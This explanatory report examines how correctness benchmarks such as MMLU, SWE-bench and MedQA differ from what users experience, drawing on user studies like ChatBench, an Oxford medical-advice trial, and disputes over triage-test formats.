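# Why benchmarks that score correct answers miss helpfulness, recoverability and context in real use

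## What does a correctness benchmark measure, and what does it leave out?

An artificial intelligence benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers give to different models to compare them. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use the scores to choose a model. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which take in and produce text and are used in chatbots and coding assistants.

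A correctness benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a stored right answer or a set of tests. The stored answer or test result is the ground truth. The grader decides whether an output passes, and it may be a few lines of code that compare two strings, a test suite, a person or another model. Users want correct answers, but they also want their task done, a chance to catch mistakes, and advice that fits their circumstances. The blog post *Beyond the Leaderboard* objects that "real users care about helpfulness, recoverability, and context", and none of these is easy to score. Following two test items through to their scores helps show how fair this objection is.

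### From prompt to score

The best-known multiple-choice test is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from law to college chemistry, many of them from practice exams. One high-school mathematics item invents three units. Four daps are worth seven yaps, five yaps are worth three baps, and the model has to work out the number of daps in 42 baps. The options, from A to D, are 28, 21, 40 and 30. (42 baps make 70 yaps, and 70 yaps make 40 daps, so the stored answer is C.)

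The prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, shows up to five solved examples, then gives the question, the options and the word "Answer". In the original set-up, the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D as the next piece of text, and the grader takes the most likely letter as the model's choice. The model writes no explanation. The item scores 1 if the chosen letter is C, the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

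The accuracy score doesn't measure a model's confidence. A model that gives C a 30% probability, and each other option slightly less, earns the same mark as one that gives C 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues measured confidence separately and found that GPT-3's average confidence could be up to 24% off its actual accuracy. This matters because confidence is one of the few clues a user has that an answer needs checking.

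The coding counterpart is SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that fixed a reported problem and included tests that failed before the fix and passed after it.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces an item from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The reported problem is that Django's login function queries the database even when there is no username. The model gets the report and the whole codebase from before the fix, but not the tests, and must return a patch (a file of edits). The human programmer's patch added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. The grader applies the model's patch and runs the tests that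 failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with older tests (a median of 51 per item) that check whether anything else broke. The item counts as solved only if every test passes.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items in SWE-bench. By early 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 items that engineers had checked by hand, had reached 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the subset because models had seen items in training and many tests rejected correct fixes. The systems that take such tests today are usually agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions, such as changing files or records, as well as reply in text.

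### The score and the user's stake

The two tests look very different, but the arithmetic at the end is the same. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the items and $y_i$ the ground truth for item $i$. Let $m(x_i)$ be the model's output, and let $g$ be the grader, which returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score is

$$S(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g\big(m(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two ways to interpret this average. Benchmark accuracy is performance on these particular $N$ questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty because the benchmark's items are only a sample, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. However, the wider population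 still contains only questions of the benchmark's own kind, and a larger sample of exam questions would still not involve anyone who needs the answers.

What a user has at stake takes more symbols. One way to write it is

$$V(m) = \mathbb{E}_{u,s}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \mid m,u,s}\big[\,b(c,u,s) - k(c,u,s) - e(c,u,s)\,\big].$$

Here $u$ is the user, $s$ is the situation, and $c$ is the course of the conversation, including what the user does with it. The benefit $b$ is how much better the task turns out than it would have without the AI, leaving errors aside. The effort $k$ is the extra time and trouble of using the AI, and is negative if the AI saves time. The last term, $e$, is the harm from errors. The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs are averages, one over the users and situations that actually occur and the other over the ways a conversation might go.

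The error term deserves a closer look. If the user or the AI catches and repairs a given error with probability $q$, at cost $r$, and the error otherwise does harm $h$, its expected cost is

$$q\,r + (1-q)\,h.$$

Suppose a wrong answer wastes five minutes if the user spots it and ten hours if they don't. Two models each answer 95% of questions correctly, so $S$ is the same for both. If users spot 90% of the first model's errors and 10% of the second's, the average error wastes about an hour with the first model and about nine hours with the second.

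So $S$ does not include $u$, $s$ or anything that happens after the output. It also weights every item equally, whereas $V$ weights situations by how often they arise. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) used a dataset that maps more than four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude onto 35,014 occupational tasks. They found that the 100 most frequent tasks made up just over half of all use. They sorted what people wanted into six capabilities, such as summarizing, reviewing work and structuring data, and found large gaps in how existing benchmarks cover them. They also note that evaluators often overlook the time and effort that the AI saves.

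$V$ rises linearly with $S$ if a program gives a model a problem and uses the output unchanged, the right answer is the same regardless of who asks, and every error does equal harm. Some real uses come close to meeting these conditions, but a conversation with a worried patient does not.

The rest of this report calls $S$ an AI-alone score, which is the accuracy of a model given the whole task with no person involved. The user-with-AI score is the accuracy of people who do the same task by conversing with the model. It is closer to $V$ because it involves a real $u$ and a real $c$, but it still counts only right and wrong answers.

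### Three qualities, and correct answers that lack them

Helpfulness is how much better a person's task goes with the AI than without it, counting the time and effort of using it. In the formula, it is the whole of $V$. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly explains "genuinely helpful" as benefiting the people and businesses they work with. Suppose someone asks why a spreadsheet column adds up wrongly, and the reply lists eleven things that can cause this, with the actual cause ninth. The user spends forty minutes working through the list and would have found the fault sooner alone. A grader that checks whether the reply contains the actual cause would still pass it.

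*Usability paradigms and principles*, 1993 teaching material by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, defines recoverability as the "ability of user to take corrective action once an error has been recognized". It distinguishes backward recovery (undoing the step) from forward recovery (continuing from the current state and putting things right). For AI, the definition must also cover noticing the error, since a fluent wrong answer may never strike anyone as wrong. Recoverability here therefore means how likely a mistake is to be noticed and corrected, and how much effort or loss that involves, whether the user or the AI corrects it. In the formula, it is the joint effect of $q$, $r$ and $h$. For example, a user asks for a command that deletes every photo in a folder but names the wrong folder. The command is correct, but it deletes the photos permanently without first listing the files, so the user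 loses them. Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction ask designers to make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong.

Contextual appropriateness is how well a response fits the particular user, purpose and situation, including facts that the user has not stated. It is the way $b$ changes with $u$ and $s$. A tenant who asks how to cure a damp wall may get a sound account of the standard repair, injecting a waterproof barrier into the brickwork, but a tenant has no right to carry it out. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on AI support for patients, reports in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that language models repeatedly produce texts that upset patients or are otherwise unsuitable.

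Helpfulness, recoverability and context overlap, since a response that doesn't suit the situation usually doesn't help either. They are still worth separating because problems with each need different fixes and different experiments to test for them.

### Construct validity

Reasoning, like a personality trait, can't be measured directly the way height can. Psychologists have long faced this problem, and social scientists call such a quantity a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs too. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Part of the evidence for it is statistical. Several tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity).

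A benchmark's validity therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends that evaluators state the claim before checking whether the test supports it. A high MMLU score is decent evidence that a model can answer exam questions. Using the same score to claim that the model will help a student who is stuck requires a further argument, which often nobody supplies.

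Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

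Exact matching against a stored answer was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks and exclusively by 40.7%. Human ratings appeared in 13.0%, and 17.1% used an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. LLM judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that are sometimes weighted. Some tests also use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person in a test conversation. A later section covers the problems with LLM judges and simulated users.

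Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted even a mere suggestion that a paper's design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are less precise than the decimals suggest. Only 46 of the papers had two independent reviewers, whose agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they have reservations about extending the result to "logical reasoning".

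Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the pattern in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. Social scientists who measure something like democracy work through four levels: the background concept with its competing meanings, an explicit definition that ties it to things one can observe, the instruments, and the measurements. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to skip the definition and go straight from the background concept to the instruments. For example, among the benchmarks presented as tests of "mathematical reasoning", one starts from problem-solving ability and another from what AI might contribute to mathematical research, and neither bases its questions on a full definition.

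For helpfulness, the missing step might produce a definition like "minutes saved by newly qualified nurses writing discharge notes, at equal quality". It is meant to be narrow and easy to argue with, so that nurses and patients can point out anything important it leaves out, such as whether the patient understands the note. They would struggle to do that from the scoring code. Another hospital might reasonably choose a different definition, and Wallach and colleagues hold that an instrument validated in one context needs checking again before anyone uses it in another.

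They also respond to the objection that present evaluations are flawed but "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They say that was tolerable until these systems spread into so many real settings. Their position paper contains no trial showing that evaluators who followed the four levels made better predictions than those who didn't. The diagnosis is still convincing because it explains what Bean and colleagues counted.

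### Why correctness benchmarks dominate

Scoring correct answers has practical advantages. Once the items exist, a grader can mark thousands of outputs overnight and cheaply, while a study with real users needs recruitment, payment and weeks of work. The test can be repeated under the same conditions, since the model retains nothing from earlier attempts. Every model gets the same questions and the same marking, so evaluators in different countries can compare results. The verdicts are also hard to dispute, because anyone who works the problem correctly will find that 42 baps make 40 daps.

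Public bodies that advise evaluators accept most of this case. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), credits automated tests with scale and consistency. NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), says they are particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every objective. Automated tests are good for detecting models that have got worse after an update or are too weak to be worth a user trial. A tutoring model that gets the algebra wrong, for example, will not help pupils much even if it adapts its tone to them.

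Ease of scoring also determined what the benchmarks contained. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-form text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate", and Jimenez and colleagues were drawn to programming because solutions are easy to verify by running tests. Both choices were sensible, but their effect accumulates when a whole field makes them. The International Network warns of a "selection pressure" towards qualities that a machine can readily score. It recommends justifying the decision to grade automatically and checking a sample of the automatic scores against human judgements.

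Reiter tried and failed to get support for benchmarks of emotional sensitivity in texts for patients. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 later appeared to have improved at this kind of sensitivity, a journalist suggested to him that people regard abilities outside the standard benchmarks as less interesting and important. An ability that attracts little interest gets few benchmarks, and the shortage of benchmarks makes it seem unimportant, which keeps interest low.

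## Do people do as well with a model as the model does alone?

An AI-alone score and a user-with-AI score are comparable only if the tasks are the same. Lee and colleagues made an early attempt at this comparison with HALIE, released in 2022. They argued for testing language models together with the people who use them, and in one part of the project, people answered MMLU questions by chatting with a model. That part covered only 30 questions, enough to explore the idea but too few for confident comparisons.

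*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) extended the idea to 396 MMLU questions from five subjects: elementary, high-school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios, in which the reader judges whether people in short stories did something clearly wrong. The researchers first removed faulty questions, since a wrong answer key would have spoiled the comparison.

The main study used 650 people in the United States, hired through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person answered a few questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, without being told which one it was. It was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller and weaker model from Meta. Some people had to answer each of the nine questions alone before chatting, while the others could go straight to the chatbot. Everyone earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

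Chang and colleagues blocked copying and pasting in the interface, so participants had to type in the question themselves. They reasoned that someone with a real question usually has it in their head. This is a sensible way to imitate everyday questions, but it makes the study a poor guide to how well a student would do by photographing a worksheet.

For the AI-alone scores, the models got the complete questions and answer options, 50 times each, in two formats. In the letter-only format, which public leaderboards use, the model gets the usual MMLU prompt and must reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, it gets the question with no further instructions and can write out its working. GPT-4o then extracts the final answer from the reply. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the column for people with the model covers those who went straight to the chatbot.

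| Subject | Model | People alone | People with the model | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | GPT-4o | 78 | 92 | 74 | 99 |
| High-school mathematics | GPT-4o | 41 | 70 | 49 | 85 |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 28 | 52 | 44 | 73 |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 84 | 96 | 97 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 79 | 80 | 72 |
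| Elementary mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 81 | 86 | 43 | 88 |
| High-school mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 45 | 62 | 30 | 64 |
| College mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 40 | 46 | 30 | 41 |
| Conceptual physics | Llama-3.1-8b | 46 | 67 | 57 | 62 |
| Moral scenarios | Llama-3.1-8b | 79 | 72 | 31 | 49 |

The letter-only score differed from the user-with-AI score by 21 percentage points on average, and was the lower of the two in eight of the ten rows. Llama-3.1-8b got 43% on elementary mathematics when it had to answer with only a letter, while people using it got 86%. People contributed little to this increase, because the same model got 88% when it could write out its working.

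The free-text score was closer, at 10 points away on average. On that measure, GPT-4o's users scored 7 to 21 points lower than GPT-4o alone in every subject except moral scenarios. Users of Llama-3.1-8b roughly matched the model alone in mathematics and beat it by 23 points in moral scenarios. They did slightly better still on moral scenarios without the model, though that difference could be chance. So whether people seem to waste a model's ability or add to it depends partly on how the evaluator prompts the model when testing it alone.

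When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o led Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points, averaged over the subjects. When people used the models, the lead shrank to 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who answered alone first. Chang and colleagues suggest that a small model running on the user's own device might therefore be the better choice in some circumstances. I'd be careful with that conclusion, because people who already know half the answers will score decently with any chatbot, which narrows the gap between the totals.

 

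GPT-4o raised its group's score by about 20 points over what the group managed alone, and Llama-3.1-8b raised its group's by about 8. By the earlier definition of helpfulness, the larger model still helped more than twice as much.

A developer deciding which weaknesses to fix also needs to know which questions users will get wrong. Across individual questions, AI-alone free-text accuracy and user-with-AI accuracy had a correlation of about 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Each question had only a handful of user answers, so chance would lower the correlation somewhat. But when Chang and colleagues simulated users who did exactly as well as the model, the correlation was still between 0.88 and 0.94. AI-alone accuracy was even less correlated with how much the chatbot improved people's answers, at about 0.26.

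### How people lose right answers and rescue wrong ones

Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user types something close to the original question, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. GPT-4o classified the conversations. Users were not allowed to paste, which presumably lowered the figure.

To see how conversations go wrong, Chang and colleagues examined those in which the user got a question wrong that the same model alone got right in all 50 attempts. Over 300 of these conversations were with GPT-4o. In 36% of them, the model gave the right answer and the user chose something else. In 43% it never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8b gave the right answer less often, in 23% of 116 conversations. Most of these users did not open with a close rewording of the question, and many asked a related question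 that left out something important.

One of the study's mathematics questions shows how a small omission by the user can lead to a wrong answer. A bag holds 4 red and 6 blue marbles, someone draws two without putting the first one back, and the user has to find the probability that they are the same color. The answer is 7/15. If the user forgets to mention that the first marble stays out, a model that treats it as put back will correctly calculate 13/25, or 0.52. That isn't one of the four options, and the closest is 8/15, which is wrong. An attentive user might notice the mismatch and reread the question, but outside an exam there are no options to compare the answer with.

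Users also answered some questions correctly with the help of a model that, alone, got them right less than 10% of the time. Chang and colleagues found that in nearly half of these conversations the model gave the right answer, which suggests that the user's wording suited it better than the benchmark's. In about a tenth, the model began with a wrong answer or none and improved as the conversation went on. When the model never gave the right answer, the user chose it anyway, sometimes by spotting the mistake and presumably sometimes by luck. Users overrode Llama-3.1-8b more often than GPT-4o, which helps explain why the gap between the models narrowed.

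Among people who answered alone first, the chatbot's help turned 54% of wrong answers into right ones and 10% of right answers into wrong ones. Such help is useful to someone who is stuck, but less so to someone who usually knows the answer and consults the chatbot to be safe.

### Ten medical scenarios

Someone with a bad headache has to work out what to mention, which is harder than working from an exam question that shows which facts matter. Andrew Bean, who also led the benchmark review described earlier, studied this situation in a randomized trial at Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

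Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). For each case, they agreed on the right course of action, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the ground truth.

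Participants read a case as though it were happening to them, chose a course of action, and named the conditions they had considered. One group had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, one had Llama 3, and one had Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. A response counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list, even if its other guesses were wrong.

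Given the full text of the cases, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

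### Where the diagnosis got lost

Some of the loss happened before users chose a diagnosis, because the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than alone. GPT-4o's rate fell from 94.7% alone to 65.7% in conversation, Llama 3's from 99.2% to 67.0%, and Command R+'s from 90.8% to 73.2%. Command R+ had the lowest rate alone and the highest in conversation, although the differences between models in conversation are small enough to be chance.

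To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones case never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones. Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model might suggest.

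*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the part of the problem that comes before a well-formed question. In a clinic, it is the doctor's job to close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history matched the one that doctors finally accepted. A benchmark that supplies a complete written case gives the model much of the information that a doctor would have to get by taking a history.

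The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a minor detail in the user's message (in one case the words "Saudi Arabia"), and two first made a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more details. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In one pair of transcripts, two GPT-4o users with the hemorrhage case described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The New York Times, in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). A doctor would also notice that word, since sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding, but would have asked the other patient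 how the headache began. A stiff neck with sensitivity to light is worrying even if the headache wasn't sudden.

More of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Users' final answers named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on it. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have given about 34%, so people could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. Two participants' explanations suggest they judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

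Users could sometimes recover from a model's mistake. In one case, Llama 3 at first misread the symptoms of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), but the user redirected the conversation and reached a correct conclusion.

People using the models were 60 points less accurate than the models alone at naming conditions, but only about 12 points less accurate at choosing a course of action. A patient can make the right decision without identifying the condition, for example by going to hospital without suspecting a brain hemorrhage. The smaller gap is less reassuring than it seems, because the models alone chose the right course of action only a little over half the time, which left less room for their users to do worse.

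The participants might not have noticed a problem. Those who used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more willing to recommend language models for medical purposes.

### What the medical exam scores predicted

Developers often support claims about a model's medical ability with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their ten cases and tested the same three models on them. This gave 30 comparisons, one for each pairing of model and case.

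On MedQA, the models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. Their scores were higher than their users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and at choosing a course of action in 26. In several comparisons, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The MedQA scores were also largely unrelated to how well users did in each case.

Some of that missing relationship is probably noise. Only six MedQA questions covered tinnitus and ten covered subarachnoid hemorrhage, so a single question could move a score by 17 or 10 points. Noise doesn't explain why the exam scores were so much higher than the users' results, however. (Simulated patients were a poor guide too, as a later section explains.)

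The trial has other limits. The participants imagined their symptoms, without the fear or pain that might make a real patient more careful or less coherent. They earned £2.25 each and worked from a written description, which real patients don't have. Bean and colleagues added the AI-alone tests after registering their plan for the human trial. They collected the human data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how people would do with a chatbot today. Whether users omit symptoms and struggle to choose between suggestions depends less on the model, although a model that asked better questions could reduce both problems.

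### Trials with newer models and other users

Newer models do better alone, at least on some medical tasks. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on respiratory questions. GPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of its high-risk responses, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. No patients took part, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement would reach a user.

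*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no laboratory experience on difficult biology questions. Some had only internet access, while others could also use several 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment, a far better result than the Oxford study's.

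Even so, the participants often did worse than the models did alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, people with the models scored 42%, while the best model alone scored about 60%. The participants had each question as a document, so they had less need than ChatBench users to reconstruct it from memory. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many relied on the models too little. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

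The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, on which people with the models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues propose that people and models could complement each other on less structured problems. But this result is weaker evidence than the general pattern, because participants could search the internet and some had found questions from the test posted there in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on the test early because of those posted questions.

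Trusting the model more helps only when the model is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. They were not told in their invitations that the model's answers were wrong on some of the items. As the title reports, the model's help made the physicians more accurate overall but also led some of them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. Deferring to the model will therefore look wiser in a trial where it is nearly always right than in one with more planted errors.

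In another randomized trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of students with a language model listed the correct diagnosis first, compared with 32.4% of those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. Medical training may account for much of the contrast with the Oxford trial, since medical students know which findings to give the model and can recognize a plausible diagnosis. The tasks also differed, so comparing the two trials can't show how much training matters. But with results this different, it is hard to defend a single figure for how well people do with a model.

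### When the format makes the model look worse

All of these trials use the AI-alone score to measure what the model can do. But that score can change a lot even with no user involved, as ChatBench's two AI-alone formats showed. A 2026 dispute about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, shows the same problem where the stakes are higher.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health judged urgency. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. They told it in the prompt to choose even if it would normally ask a question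 first.

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies, which was the result that drew attention. That figure comes from 33 of 64 responses to just four cases, which were a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors.

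OpenAI told Pulse, a UK publication for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They had no access to ChatGPT Health and used other leading models instead.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested five models on 17 new cases. The models scored 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when they got messages in a patient's style and could answer freely. The effect was much larger in the asthma case, where the researchers kept the content the same and changed only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 correctly recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to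 25. Two Claude models got all 25 right either way.

In March 2026, based on this experiment alone, the researchers blamed triage failures on the format rather than the models' ability. They then ran a more careful experiment, and the overall result reversed. This time they tested six models on all 60 original cases and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. A doctor checked that the patient-style rewrites preserved the facts and the urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that didn't.

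| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Overall accuracy | Under-triage of the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The models were now least accurate when they answered patient-style messages freely, and most accurate when they had to choose a lettered option for the same messages. So Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance, and changed the paper's title.

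The four-letter scale helps explain how the answer format can raise or lower a score. It has no option for "today". When the ketoacidosis case included no test results, the models' free-text answers typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two LLM judges had to turn that advice into one letter. They scored the main recommendation and often chose C, which counted as a failure. When the models had to pick the letter themselves, they chose D every time, which raised the score. In the earlier asthma case, having to pick a letter lowered the score, because three models that recommended emergency care in prose usually chose a less urgent letter.

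In the four emergency cases, all the under-triaged free-text answers were same-day recommendations of this kind that the judges had marked as C. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. A single-message test can only exclude such answers or score them as if the conversation had ended.

The benchmark's answer key was also open to question. A doctor reviewed a small sample of difficult responses without seeing the judges' labels. On the 15 most contested, the doctor's view of the right level of care fell within the benchmark's accepted range only six times. Some of the "failures" may therefore not have been failures, although one doctor's opinion of 15 responses is too little evidence to reject the answer key.

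Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the experiment. The models wrote a new response for each format, so a difference in score could come from different advice as well as from different scoring. The results show that the measured failure rate depends heavily on the format, but not that the models' triage is safe.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy. They cite the Oxford trial as evidence that real patients leave out symptoms and misapply advice, so a model that fails on clearly written cases is unlikely to do better with real patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real patient can also answer questions. Both are right about how patients behave, but neither team can tell from its experiments which effect is larger, because no patient took part and no conversation went past the first reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues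 propose what they call the most important missing experiment in this field, a test in which the model can ask questions and receives answers written in advance.

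## What happens when the right answer depends on who is asking?

Benchmarks usually store one answer for each prompt, so the test that Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose doesn't fit the usual design. That design works if the prompt alone settles the answer, as it does for the number of daps in 42 baps. If the answer also depends on the user and the situation, the same prompt can have several right answers, and whoever writes the key has to pick one and ignore the others.

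Suppose a train company's chatbot often gets the question "How do I get a refund?" Of the people who ask, 60% bought their ticket online and need a web form. The other 40% bought it at a station and need to go to the ticket office. The benchmark's answer key is based on the majority, so the stored answer is the web form.

| What the model does | Score on the benchmark | Users who get the right answer | Replies needed |
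|---|---|---|---|
| Always says A | 100% | 60% | 1 |
| Asks where the user bought the ticket, then answers | 0% | 100% | 2 |

The second model scores 0% because a single-turn test ends after the first reply, and a question isn't the stored answer.

Asking isn't always the better choice, though. Suppose the extra turn costs every user 20 seconds and a wrong answer costs ten minutes. Always saying A then wastes four minutes per user on average (40% of ten minutes), so the question is well worth asking. If a wrong answer costs only 30 seconds, guessing wastes 12 seconds on average and the question is a nuisance. In general, asking pays when

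$$t < (1-p)\,w,$$

where $t$ is the cost of the extra turn, $p$ is the share of users who need the most common answer, and $w$ is the cost of a wrong one. The answer key contains none of these three numbers.

A model could also give both answers and explain who needs which. That works well for two kinds of ticket, but badly when there are ten cases to read through or when users don't know which case is theirs.

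### How often the prompt settles the answer

Benchmark designers can avoid this problem by choosing only questions like "What is the capital of France?", but many of the questions people ask are not like that. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare language models. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask their own questions and vote on the replies. GPT-4o labeled 27% of the queries as closed-ended, meaning they call for a specific, concise answer. It labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information (a query could get several labels).

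The right answer to an open-ended question doesn't necessarily depend on who is asking, so the 76% overstates the problem. A better guide is the 1,881 queries, a little over half, that three language models all classified as needing more context.

Malaviya and colleagues then supplied context as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up is whether the user has high blood pressure. They compared pairs of models with no context, with context for the evaluators only, and with context for both the evaluators and the models. Three people judged each pair of replies, and so did five LLM judges. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the majority preferred each model in one of the pairs. The rest were ties.

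| Who had the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLM judges: GPT-4o | LLM judges: Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 49 | 39 | 53 |
| Evaluators only | 41 | 51 | 54 | 46 |
| Evaluators and models | 53 | 33 | 68 | 32 |

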